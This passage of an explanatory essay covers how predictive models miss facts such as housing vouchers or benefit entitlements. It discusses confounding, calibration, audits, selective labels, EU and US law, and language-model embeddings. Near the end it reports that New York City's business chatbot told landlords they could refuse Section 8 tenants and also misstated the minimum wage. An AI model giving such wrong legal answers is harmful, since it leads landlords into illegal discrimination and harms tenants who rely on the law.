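Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables affecting both the features and the outcome, lie behind many such losses. They give state eligibility rules for food stamps as an example of a difference between populations. They also offer an explanation for Nastl and Hardt's finding that models with all the available features travel better than models restricted to causes. Like the last building in the voucher example, a feature that isn't a cause can carry information about a hidden confounder, and they prove that under certain conditions adding it reduces conditional shift. (*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, which a later section covers, looks for the missing context in a language model instead.)

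Their evidence that confounding is common in real data is weaker. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to measure several kinds of shift in eight TableShift datasets. They reported that conditional shift was the largest in all eight. For food stamps, they reported a conditional shift of 2.118 and a covariate shift of 0.108.

The first number can't be right. Whether a family receives food stamps is a yes-or-no question, and the answer to such a question contains at most one bit of information, so no measure of shift in that answer can exceed 1. The four measures in the paper also have to satisfy an identity, in which *X* is the features, *Y* the outcome and *E* the population:

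$$I(X;E)+I(Y;E\mid X)=I(Y;E)+I(X;E\mid Y).$$

The conditional shift, *I*(*Y*;*E*|*X*), works out to about 0.05 for food stamps, less than the covariate shift. By this calculation, conditional shift exceeds covariate shift in three of the eight datasets: diabetes, hypertension and public insurance. Public insurance has the largest conditional shift, 0.42, which would fit the idea that disability rules matter there. But the other measures may also have errors, so this is only a hint. The researchers did not observe any confounders, so they asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest what these might be.

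Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) observe in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* that populations often still differ after researchers adjust for every recorded feature. They treat the remaining difference as random, the sum of many small local differences that favour no particular direction. Their method estimates an average outcome in the destination population and widens the margin of error to allow for these differences. In tests on three datasets, including the census survey, it had smaller errors than methods that only reweight people by their features.

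That assumption suits differences such as how hospitals refer patients, but suits a known rule much less well. Medicaid expansion pushes coverage in one direction for everyone it affects. An analyst who treated it as noise would get a more realistic margin of error for Louisiana, but the estimate itself would still be too low.

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, explain a different quantity, the change in a model's average prediction. Their method attributes it to changes in how common particular groups are, such as employed people who earn less than $50,000. It needs no outcomes from the destination, so a bank could use it as soon as applications arrive, before any loans go bad. For the same reason, it can't detect conditional shift. If Nebraska and Louisiana had had the same mix of residents, the Nebraska model's average prediction would have been the same in both states,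 and the method would have found no change to explain, even though Louisiana insured more people.

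## Finding the omission before the system is used

The California researchers could test their guess about language because the census had already collected data on it. A developer usually has only the training table, which can fit two very different accounts of how the world works.

Suppose that in one world vouchers make no difference, and every tenant with a low credit score has an 18.6 percent risk of missing rent. In another world, 10 percent of these tenants hold vouchers and have a 6 percent risk, while the rest have a 20 percent risk. The landlord records credit scores and missed rent but not vouchers. The average risk for low-credit tenants is 18.6 percent in both worlds. If tenants' outcomes are independent, every possible table of records is as likely in one world as in the other.

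A statistical test's result depends only on the table, so each result is equally likely in both worlds. If the test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time in the first world, it will detect the missing voucher only 5 percent of the time in the second. More records of the same kind would not improve the test. DISDE would require a second place where outcomes differ, and sensitivity bounds would require a guess at how strong the missing variable is. The landlord needs information from outside the table to tell the two worlds apart.

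### Calibration in many groups at once

The model passes an ordinary calibration check in both worlds, because 18.6 percent of the tenants given an 18.6 percent chance of missing rent do miss it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a much stricter standard, multicalibration. It requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, such as all the groups a developer can define by combining four recorded features. The groups can overlap and need not be defined by race or sex.

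The training method starts with any model and looks for a group in which cases given the same predicted value have outcomes that don't match it. It moves those predictions towards the observed rate, then searches again until it finds no large disagreement. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a developer can check a great many groups. The corrections reduce overall accuracy little or not at all.

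Multicalibration can help when a model predicts poorly for a group that the recorded features identify. No combination of those features picks out voucher holders in the two-worlds example, so multicalibration can't help them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define a person's true risk as the probability given all the information available to the algorithm, which makes a voucher holder's true risk 18.6 percent in both worlds. They acknowledge that the recorded attributes may be too limited for their guarantee to mean much.

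### What a proxy adds

If the data include a proxy for vouchers, it can help distinguish the two worlds. In the earlier example, 135 of the 1,000 low-credit applicants came from buildings where many tenants held vouchers. About 25 of them would miss rent in the first world, compared with about 14 in the second. A multicalibration check that included these buildings could detect this difference. It would not show that vouchers were the cause, since the buildings might have better managers.

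If another source shows how many tenants in each kind of building hold vouchers, the landlord can also put limits on the possible error. Suppose a housing agency reports that 90 of the 135 tenants hold vouchers, as do 10 of the other 865. On average, 14.4 of the 135 miss rent, and all or none of these could be voucher holders. Among the other 865, all ten holders could miss rent, or none. So between 0 and 24.4 of the 100 holders miss rent, whereas without the proxy the range was 0 to 100.

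In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) work out such ranges for differences between groups when one dataset has decisions, outcomes and proxies, and another has the proxies and people's group membership. They prove that the two datasets generally can't determine the true difference unless someone links them person by person. A single estimate would therefore be misleading, even when the proxy is quite good. In the voucher example, the range still includes both 6 and 18.6 percent.

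Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, give a simpler limit that needs only the proxy's error rate, *e*, and the model's mean squared error, MSE:

$$\text{error for the true group}\le\text{error for the proxy group}+\min\!\left(e,\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}\cdot e}\right).$$

They tested it on about 200,000 Californian census records. In one test, they removed sex from the data and predicted who had public health insurance. A column on recent births helped to infer sex, and the proxy for women misclassified 7.9 percent of people. The guaranteed limit on miscalibration fell from about 0.25 to about 0.09 after they multicalibrated the model on the proxy groups. In a similar test that left out race and predicted income, the limit fell from 0.21 to 0.13.

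These limits are weaker than they look for small groups, because the measure multiplies a group's average error by its share of the population. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population can never score above 0.05, however large the model's error, so a guarantee of 0.09 doesn't limit the error for that group. For the voucher holders, the proxy misclassifies 55 people in 1,000 and the limit is about 0.066. Because they make up 10 percent of the population, that limit allows an average error of 66 percentage points, while their actual average error is 12.6 points.

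### Listing the rules

The cheapest way to bring in outside knowledge is a rule inventory, a list of the laws, contract terms and benefits that could change the outcome. It needs the written rules, a description of every column, and someone who knows how the rules work in practice. For each rule, the developer asks whom it affects, what it changes and which column carries that information. An inventory for a tenant-screening model might begin like this:

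| Rule | What it changes | Column that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| A voucher pays most of the rent | The tenant's share of the rent | None |
| A hardship exemption waives the minimum rent | The share of tenants in hardship | Income, in part |
| A temporary law bans evictions | Whether missed rent leads to a court case | Date of the tenancy |
| Credit bureaus delete old bankruptcies | Whether a past bankruptcy appears | None, by design |

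*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) gives the removal of old bankruptcies from American credit reports as an example of a moral choice built into data. Credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, because lawmakers decided that it should stop counting against people. An inventory of missing data should therefore separate deliberate omissions from accidental ones.

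Developers should record when and where each rule applied. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a task such as predicting heart disease means predicting it under particular hospitals' protocols for tests and drugs. The paper also discusses "zombie predictions", a term from Koepke and Robinson's 2018 work on American courts. Risk scores trained on records from before a bail reform, or before courts offered services that help defendants, can keep overestimating risk afterwards. A developer who writes down the dates of the reform and the training data has a good chance of noticing this.

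An inventory of the relevant rules and benefits doesn't require outcome data, so a developer can make one before training a model. It might take a lawyer and a benefits adviser a few days, or longer if the model will be used in many states. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* observes that most institutional data exist for administration. Many rules will therefore have no column in the dataset, and the developer will have to choose which of them to investigate. The developer should rank them by how much they change the outcome for each person affected, because ranking them by their effect on overall accuracy would put rare benefits last.

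The method fails if nobody involved has heard of the rule. People who help claimants, such as the staff at the Somerville agency, may be better at taking the inventory than the company's engineers. An inventory also can't measure how much harm an omission does, and it will miss unwritten habits, such as doctors sending asthmatic patients to intensive care.

### Comparing two people who differ in one fact

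Testers can check each entitlement on the list with a paired case. They describe two people who differ only in that entitlement, work out what the rule implies for each, and compare this with the scores the system gives them. Fair-housing groups use a related method when they send two people with matching finances to ask about the same apartment.

A tester can compare two applicants with the same credit file and the same rent, only one of whom has a voucher. As in the SafeRent case, a score meant to predict the landlord's losses should differ between them. If the application form has no place to enter a voucher, the tester knows before running the model that the two scores will be the same.

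The omission can also reverse the order of applicants. Mitchell and colleagues note that one person can have a higher predicted risk than another with one set of features and a lower one with a different set. A model without a voucher column predicts an 18.6 percent risk for a voucher holder with low credit, so it would rank them behind a third applicant who has better credit, no voucher and a 12 percent risk. With a voucher column, the model would predict a 6 percent risk for the voucher holder and rank them first.

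Paired cases work best when the law determines the right answer. Suppose two British claimants each have £30,000 in the bank, but one claimant's money is compensation that doesn't count towards the savings limit. A model that flags both for exceeding the limit has missed this legal distinction. In the rent example, a tester can infer from the voucher's terms that the risk of late payment should be lower, but not whether a 14-point reduction is right.

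Testing each pair takes minutes and requires no past outcomes, but the tester must have access to the model and choose realistic pairs. If people receive a benefit automatically based on their income, two people with the same income can't differ in whether they have it, so identical scores wouldn't indicate an error.

### Adding the fact to a sample

Only a linked audit measures the error. The auditor takes people with known outcomes, uses a register to identify which of them had the entitlement, and compares their predicted and observed outcomes. For housing vouchers, the auditor needs people's scores and payment histories, matched to the housing agency's records.

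The sample need not be large if the error is. Suppose the auditor finds 60 low-credit voucher holders, each with a predicted risk of 18.6 percent. The model then predicts that about 11 will miss rent. If each has a real risk of *r*, the probability that five or fewer do is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{60}{k}r^k(1-r)^{60-k}.$$

The probability of five or fewer is 2.3 percent if *r* is 18.6 percent, as the model predicts, and 85 percent if *r* is 6 percent. An auditor who treats five or fewer as evidence of an overestimate would rarely flag a sound model and would usually catch this faulty one.

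If 10 percent of low-credit tenants hold vouchers, the auditor would have to match about 600 such tenants to find 60 holders. Starting from the agency's list would be quicker. Detecting smaller errors requires far more people. If vouchers lowered the risk only from 20 to 13 percent, the model would predict 19.3 percent, and the auditor would need about 280 holders for an 80 percent chance of detecting the error.

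The auditor should check whether predictions match outcomes within each group. Comparing the model's accuracy between groups would be a mistake. In the example, its average squared error is 0.072 for voucher holders and 0.160 for other tenants, even though it predicts three times the voucher holders' actual risk. Their error is lower because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone pays. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* argues more generally that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups.

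Real voucher holders will also differ from other tenants in income and credit, so the same paper suggests reweighting the whole population until its features match the group's, then comparing the model's performance on the group and the reweighted population. In tests on census data, performance still differed for racial and ethnic groups after this adjustment when the model predicted public insurance, but it differed less when the model predicted income. A remaining difference suggests that the group label carries information the features lack. It doesn't show which fact is missing, and a badly fitted model can make the comparison misleading.

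The hardest part is obtaining the data, since the audit may need an agreement with the agency and a lawful way to match names. Matching errors hide part of the problem. If a fifth of the supposed voucher holders actually had none, the group's risk would appear to be 8.8 percent instead of 6. Asking tenants for consent avoids some legal difficulties, but those who agree may be more organised than those who don't.

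### Showing the patterns to people who know the rules

Experts can also review what the model has learned, as doctors did with asthma. They need a list of legal thresholds and either a model they can read or graphs of how its predictions change with each feature. It helps if they write down what they expect before seeing the graphs, because people can think of a plausible reason for almost any curve.

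Suppose households with incomes up to $20,000 automatically get a heating grant that cuts their risk of missing a payment from 15 to 9 percent. A flexible model with an income column would learn a jump from 9 to 15 percent at that income. Its predictions would be right, but a reviewer could see from the jump that they depend on a rule that could change. If households had to claim the grant and only half of those eligible did, the jump would be from 12 to 15 percent. The model would then overestimate the risk for claimants and underestimate it for eligible households that didn't claim, and the reviewer would have reason to ask for a column recording who claims.

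Mitchell and colleagues say that readable models help people notice nonsensical results and catch errors. A review may take several experts a few days, and it fails when a rule has no visible effect on any curve.

Software that tries to learn causes from data is a poor substitute for this knowledge. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three such procedures to the same features in a standard dataset on American incomes. A possible route to unfairness could appear in one procedure's graph, be absent from another's and remain unresolved in the third. Analysts can't rely on any of these procedures to reveal a mechanism that the data omit. A report that race "does not causally affect" an outcome may mean only that the analyst's graph, with its particular variables, contained no path from race to that outcome.

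### People whose outcomes nobody knows

A linked audit can use only people whose outcomes are known, and a landlord learns how reliably a tenant pays rent only after accepting them. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long studied a related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive diagnostic test.

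D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a microlender. Repayment records showed whether the model or the loan officer was right only when the officer had accepted someone the model would have refused, because applicants the officer refused had no loan to repay.

Voucher holders are likely to be in the second position, because the old score led landlords to refuse them and a better one might accept them. Suppose landlords accepted 40 percent of low-credit holders, and 6 percent of those accepted missed rent. If none of the refused applicants would have missed rent, the risk for all holders is 2.4 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 62.4 percent. In general, if *a* is the share accepted and *r* the risk among them,

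$$ar\le\text{risk for the whole group}\le ar+(1-a).$$

The uncertainty range is as wide as the share of applicants refused. The model's 18.6 percent lies well inside that range, so the audit can show an error among accepted tenants but cannot prove one among all applicants.

An auditor can do better if landlords used only recorded facts and gave every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Accepted applicants can then represent refused ones with the same features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under assumptions of this kind, but only ranges if the decision-maker also used unrecorded information. Landlords may well have had such information. If they made exceptions for voucher holders with excellent references that were never recorded, those tenants probably paid more reliably than the refused holders would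 have, and an audit would overestimate how reliably voucher holders pay.

The other condition fails when landlords apply a strict cutoff. If they refuse everyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent, no low-credit voucher holder becomes a tenant, so the audit has no cases to examine. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about people whom every expert would refuse. Some developers assume that all these people would have had bad outcomes, which Mitchell and colleagues consider unlikely. Making that assumption about voucher holders would count the score's wrong predictions as correct.

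One solution is to accept some applicants at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested credit models on a representative sample of applicants from a lender that had done this. They found that tests on accepted borrowers alone give misleading results about methods for handling refused applicants. Adding refused applicants to the training data with guessed outcomes improved the models only modestly, and correcting the evaluation was more useful. Their evaluation method averages a model's performance over many plausible sets of outcomes for the refused applicants. Using it to decide how many people to accept raised profit by about 8 percent.

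That method relies on prior estimates of how refused applicants would have behaved. If those estimates came from a score that ignores vouchers, they would carry its error into the audit. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' guesses about how patients would have recovered when their treatment made this impossible to observe. Housing advisers could make similar guesses, but these would still be opinions about outcomes that no one observed.

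A landlord company could afford to test the voucher question by accepting some low-credit voucher holders at random. If it accepted 60, it would expect about four to miss rent if their risk is 6 percent, or about 11 if the old model is right. The agency would still pay most of the rent either way. As the pneumonia researchers recognised, the same experiment would be hard to defend in a hospital.

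A small trial could also compare two ways of deciding. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that could apply if some landlords saw applicants' voucher status and others did not, with applicants assigned to them at random. The number of people wrongly refused is

$$\text{people who would pay}-\text{people accepted who paid}.$$

Nobody knows the first number, but random assignment makes its expected share the same in both groups of applicants, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's result from the other's. The trial can therefore show whether seeing the voucher reduces mistakes without anyone learning how any refused applicant would have paid.

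### What the law asks developers to check

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring developers of high-risk systems to look for missing facts. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires them to state what their data are meant to measure, assess whether the data are suitable, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance with the Act. The data must also be sufficiently representative, as complete as possible for their purpose, and suited to the place where people will use the system.

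A missing benefit could count as a gap under these rules, especially if a company moves a model to a country with different benefits. But Article 10 does not require a list of benefits or a linked audit. A developer could take "complete" to mean that the existing columns have few blanks, and so miss a voucher that has no column. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Tenant screening is not on the list, so whether a tenant score counts as high-risk may depend on how closely it resembles a credit score.

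These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay also covers the Act's requirement that public bodies and some companies assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it.

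Technical standards are meant to explain how developers can comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Later standards could make rule inventories routine, or define completeness so narrowly that no one checks the data for missing columns.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data, including extensive automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about people. The assessment must cover the risks to those people, but the regulation does not specifically require a search for omitted features. Developers often cite the GDPR as a reason to collect less data, since data must be limited to what is necessary. The same clause requires data to be adequate for their purpose, which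 seems a fair argument for collecting a fact that changes the prediction.

The 2026 amendment may make some audits easier. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* notes that it added Article 4a on detecting bias. A Council of the EU document on the proposal said it would let developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data, with safeguards, to find and correct bias. That could help with audits of disability benefits, where the data are sensitive because they reveal something about a person's health. Holding a housing voucher is not in itself sensitive data under the GDPR, so an audit of vouchers would still depend on the ordinary rules for sharing records.

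Kallus and colleagues list recipients of public assistance among the groups that US federal credit and housing laws protect. Lenders therefore have a legal reason to check how their models treat these people. The same laws can make it harder to audit a model for racial differences, because lenders are generally not allowed to record applicants' race for credit cards, car loans and student loans.

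Voluntary guidance is more specific in places. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* asks the makers of health datasets to explain who chose each label and how, and to flag labels at high risk of bias. It mentions the use of health-care cost as a proxy for need, which was behind the hospital program's failure. Zanna and colleagues propose "Causal Cards", on which an analyst would record the assumptions and omissions behind a claim about fairness. On a card for a tenant score, the analyst could note that the score has no data on vouchers and that nobody has tested it on voucher holders. A landlord who read the card would at least know what the score leaves out, but only if the analyst had thought of vouchers.

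### Whether reviews find real faults

There is little evidence on how often such reviews find omissions before a system is used. No published trial seems to have compared rule inventories, paired cases, linked audits and expert review on the same models. The known successes come from individual cases, which don't show how many faults reviewers missed.

The case for linked records is strongest because they revealed the hospital program's bias, although the program was already in use. Readable models have also revealed faults, as in the pneumonia data. In the census experiment, reviewers correctly guessed that language was missing, but only after outcomes from Puerto Rico had shown them where to look.

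Other faults were found only after years of use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* describes the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that American cities used to decide which homeless people most needed housing. Its makers introduced it in 2013, and many cities adopted it after the federal housing department told them to standardise their assessments. Later evaluations, including one from 2021, found that it could miss how vulnerable some people were and that some groups had worse outcomes. The makers then announced that cities should phase it out. The questionnaire was not a learned model, but it shows that a widely used score can go years without an adequate check.

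Finding a fault early may not stop a project either, since Robodebt went ahead despite legal advice against it.

Researchers could test how well reviewers spot omissions by removing an important column from a dataset, as Cai and colleagues did with education. They could then give reviewers the remaining columns, the model and the local rules, and ask which fact was missing. Some reviewers should get a dataset with nothing important removed, to show how often they raise false alarms. Such a trial would take little effort because the researchers would already know what had been removed.

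## Adding the missing fact, or declining to score

A company that finds that its tenant score underrates voucher holders has four main ways to fix it. It can ask applicants whether they hold a voucher, compute who qualifies for help, use what a language model has learned about the rules, or stop scoring voucher holders and let a person decide. Each fix needs different information and can make some people worse off.

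| Repair | What it needs | Whom it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Record the benefit | An answer from each applicant, and past holders with known outcomes | Holders, if the model learns to count the benefit against them |
| Compute entitlement | Detailed household data and up-to-date rules | Recipients, if the model treats them like people who never claimed |
| Use a language model's knowledge | Some outcomes from the destination, and a check on the model's answers | Anyone to whom the model applies a wrong or outdated rule |
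| Withhold the score and refer | An answer from each applicant, but no past outcomes | Holders, if the reviewer is slower or harsher than the score |

### Asking applicants about the benefit

A landlord can ask about vouchers with one question on a form, but a learned model can't use the answers until some past tenants have both an answer and a payment history. The census researchers could add English proficiency immediately because it was already in the survey data. A landlord who starts asking today has to wait a year to see who misses rent, unless the housing agency will match its list of voucher holders to old tenancy records.

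A few voucher holders aren't enough to estimate the group's risk. If the landlord has 20 low-credit holders on file and one has missed rent, their true risk could be from almost zero to about 25 percent. That range includes both the 6 percent risk with a voucher and the 20 percent risk without one. If 15 of 250 have missed rent, the range narrows to roughly 4 to 10 percent. Finding 250 holders takes records on 2,500 low-credit tenants if a tenth of them have vouchers, and 25,000 if only 1 percent do. Where the old score led landlords to turn holders away, the records will contain even fewer of them.

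### When the model counts a voucher against people

More records won't help if having a voucher is also a sign of something else that raises the risk. Voucher holders are mostly very poor. NLIHC's *Housing Choice Vouchers*, a guide from an American housing coalition, cites government figures for 2023 showing that the average voucher household had an income of $17,835 a year. About 35 percent of these households were headed by an elderly person, and 26 percent had a member with a disability.

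Suppose a landlord records credit scores but not incomes, and has 1,000 low-credit applicants:

- 100 are poor and hold vouchers. Their risk of missing rent is 16 percent, and without the voucher it would be 30 percent.
- 200 are equally poor but have no voucher, so their risk is 30 percent.
- 700 are better off and have no voucher. Their risk is 10 percent.

Without a voucher column, the model predicts a 14.6 percent risk of missed rent for every applicant. With one, it predicts 16 percent for the 100 voucher holders and 14.4 percent for the other 900, whose average mixes 200 poor applicants with 700 better-off ones. The voucher now seems to raise the risk by 1.6 points, although it lowers a poor tenant's risk by 14 points. A landlord with a cutoff of 15 percent would accept all 1,000 applicants without the column. With it, the landlord refuses the voucher holders but still accepts the 200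 applicants who are just as poor and almost twice as likely to miss rent.

A calibration check would not expose this, because 16 percent is the correct average for holders. If income were added as well, the model would correctly treat a voucher as lowering risk, predicting 30 percent for poor applicants without one and 16 percent for those with one. The holders would still miss the cutoff, but the landlord would no longer rank them behind people at greater risk.

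Past discrimination can produce the same pattern, and in that case an income column can't correct it. Suppose the label is an eviction case instead of missed rent. Landlords who dislike the voucher scheme sue every voucher holder who misses rent, but only a quarter of the other tenants who do. If 6 percent of holders and 20 percent of others miss rent, the records show eviction cases for 6 percent of holders and 5 percent of others. A model with a voucher column would learn to treat vouchers as a bad sign. The remedy is to use a different label, such as the amount of rent lost.

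A developer can also restrict the model so that a voucher may lower the predicted risk but never raise it. In both examples the voucher would then have no effect, and everyone with the same credit would again get the same score. This would prevent the new harm to voucher holders, but their scores still wouldn't reflect the help they receive.

### Public assistance in American credit law

Lenders in the United States have less freedom to add such a column. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate against applicants because all or part of their income comes from public assistance, and a 2026 document in the Federal Register restates that ban. Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out the detailed requirements.

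Regulation B, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), bars lenders from considering whether an applicant's income comes from a public assistance programme, apart from listed exceptions. One exception lets statistically sound scoring systems use age as a predictor, provided they don't assign a negative value to being elderly, which is a one-way restriction like the one just described. That exception doesn't mention public assistance.

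The rules are looser when staff weigh an application themselves, and allow them to consider public assistance for limited purposes. One example in the official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance agency, is estimating how long the applicant will probably remain eligible for that income.

A lender therefore seems unable to add a yes-or-no column for public assistance to a statistical score, even to correct an error that hurts recipients. Congress wrote the ban to stop lenders from scoring recipients lower, and the eviction example suggests it had good reason. But the ban also prevents a model from learning that a benefit makes someone a safer borrower.

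Recording amounts may be a way to add the missing fact. A column for the rent an applicant personally has to pay would capture much of what matters about a voucher without naming who pays the rest. A court could still treat that column as a proxy for voucher status. Regulation B governs lending, so an ordinary tenant score raises legal questions mainly under housing law.

### Working out entitlement from the rules

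If nobody has recorded a benefit, a developer may be able to compute who should get it. Tax and benefit calculators, programs in which people have written out the rules as formulas, can fill in the missing column. Researchers have long used these programs to estimate what a reform would cost.

PolicyEngine offers one that covers households in the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Nigeria. The user enters each person's age and earnings, who belongs to the same family and tax unit, and the state and year. The program then applies the rules for that place and date and returns an amount. In its worked example, it calculates that two 35-year-olds in California who have children aged 7 and 4 and earn $30,000 between them are entitled to $3,924.54 in food stamps for 2026.

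A column built this way varies between people and between places. For the Nebraska insurance model, it could have recorded whether each person met their own state's Medicaid limit. But the calculator needs facts that a screening company may not have, such as the children's ages. Even large surveys lack some of these facts. *Unclaimed Support* (Popova, Vella and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that EUROMOD, a calculator for the European Union's member countries, tends to count too many recipients because surveys can't fully capture asset tests and residence requirements.

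Not everyone entitled to a benefit receives it. Popova and colleagues computed entitlements for households in a British survey and compared them with the benefits people reported receiving. In 2023, about 80 percent of eligible families received Child Benefit. Around 60 percent of those eligible for Universal Credit or the benefits it is replacing received them. Take-up of Pension Credit, a top-up for poor pensioners, fluctuated between 40 and 50 percent over the years studied.

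These estimates are probably somewhat low, because the survey misses many recipients. In official figures, take-up is 88 percent for Child Benefit and about 65 percent for Pension Credit. Other countries have similar gaps. Frey, writing for the OECD, reports that about 34 percent of French households eligible for the minimum income benefit don't receive it in a given quarter. In Belgium, an estimated 37 to 51 percent of those eligible for working-age social assistance don't receive it.

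The gap is wider for American housing vouchers, but for a different reason, because the government doesn't fund enough of them. About one in four eligible households gets any federal rental assistance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Suppose a benefit cuts the risk of a missed payment from 20 to 6 percent, and a share *t* of the people whom the calculator marks as eligible actually receive it. If claimants and non-claimants are otherwise alike, the average risk of the marked group, in percent, is

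$$20-14t.$$

The average risk among eligible people is 11.6 percent if 60 percent of them receive the benefit, and 16.5 percent if one in four does. A model trained on the computed column would learn these averages, so it would still overstate recipients' risk, by 5.6 points in the first case and 10.5 in the second. A developer who skipped the training and assigned a 6 percent risk to everyone marked as eligible would understate the risk of those who don't receive the benefit.

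The *FAQ* (2026) from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains two ways EUROMOD can adjust for take-up. The first applies a take-up rate from outside research. A rate of 1 in the model means the researchers found no reliable estimate, but it is easy to misread as full take-up. The second scales the results until total spending or the number of recipients matches official statistics. Both can correct a national total, but neither identifies which households claimed.

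Take-up also differs between groups. In the British data, disabled people claimed Universal Credit or its predecessors about 85 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 65 percent for others, so a single national rate would be wrong for both groups. Asking people whether they receive the benefit is better than any of these adjustments. The calculator is then useful for finding those who answer "no" but qualify. An electricity company could tell such customers about the subsidy, which would lower their risk.

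### What a language model can add to a table

A calculator contains only the rules that somebody has coded. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including laws, benefit guides and descriptions of local economies, so they might supply some of the context that a table omits. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested this on three census tasks: predicting income, changes of address and public health insurance. They moved models between US states in 2,550 combinations per task, or 7,650 in all. The method works as follows:

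1. Write each person's row as text, in sentences of the form "The [feature] is [value]", with a short description of the task.
2. Pass the text through a language model that converts it into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the label from the embeddings of 20,000 people in the source state.
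4. As an option, attach a second embedding of background text about the state, such as the section on its economy in Wikipedia.
5. As a further option, continue the training with 32 people from the destination whose outcomes are known.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with models trained on the ordinary table. They counted how often each method came first among the moves where the best method led by more than one percentage point in accuracy. Accuracy here means the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to two groups, the people with the outcome and the people without it.

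| Task | Embeddings came first | After training on 32 destination cases |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The embeddings did worst on public insurance, the task where differences in state rules are most likely to matter. In the 500 insurance moves with the strongest conditional shift, they made the neural network less accurate than it was with the plain table. Then training on 32 people from the destination state, such as Louisiana, raised the score by an average of 5.4 points in those 500 moves and by 1.2 points across all 2,550.

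Even the results in the first column relied on destination data, because the researchers used 32 labelled cases from each destination to choose every method's settings. For predicting insurance and changes of address, when 64 cases were available, training on half of them worked clearly better than using them all to choose settings. For predicting income, it was hardly better. A developer with no outcomes from the new place can therefore expect worse results than the table suggests.

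Once the network had trained on destination cases, adding background passages from Wikipedia raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points for insurance but reduced it for changes of address. A passage on a state's economy may not mention Medicaid. The obvious next experiment is to attach each state's eligibility rules instead, using one of today's much stronger language models.

Such text would not solve the landlord's problem within one city, because two applicants with identical rows get identical embeddings even if only one has a voucher. A language model can add information about how vouchers work, but the row doesn't show whether the applicant has one.

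### Whether language models get benefit rules right

New York City relied on a language model for the rules when it launched a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to answer business owners' questions about regulations. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found in 2024 that the chatbot told landlords they could refuse tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which is illegal in New York (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active*, 2024). It also got the minimum wage wrong and said that shops could refuse cash.

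The city added warnings and improved some answers, but problems remained. In the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the chatbot the same question about business rubbish twice. It first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The city's technology office reported accuracy above 95 percent. The auditors objected that the office had counted only recorded responses. They calculated 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025 by counting all questions asked. Of the 70 users who rated answers that July and August, 50 were dissatisfied, although people with complaints may be more likely to leave a rating.

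In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that ending it would save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

Language models have improved a great deal since 2023. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put one question about asset limits for food stamps to about 45 models and found that newer models did markedly better. In July 2025, Bock, Molisee and colleagues reported in *TaxCalcBench* that the best models calculated fewer than a third of simplified federal tax returns correctly, partly because they misjudged eligibility. Claude Fable 5.1 later scored 81.8 percent on one measure of accuracy and 91.9 percent on another in a different test of tax filing by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University.

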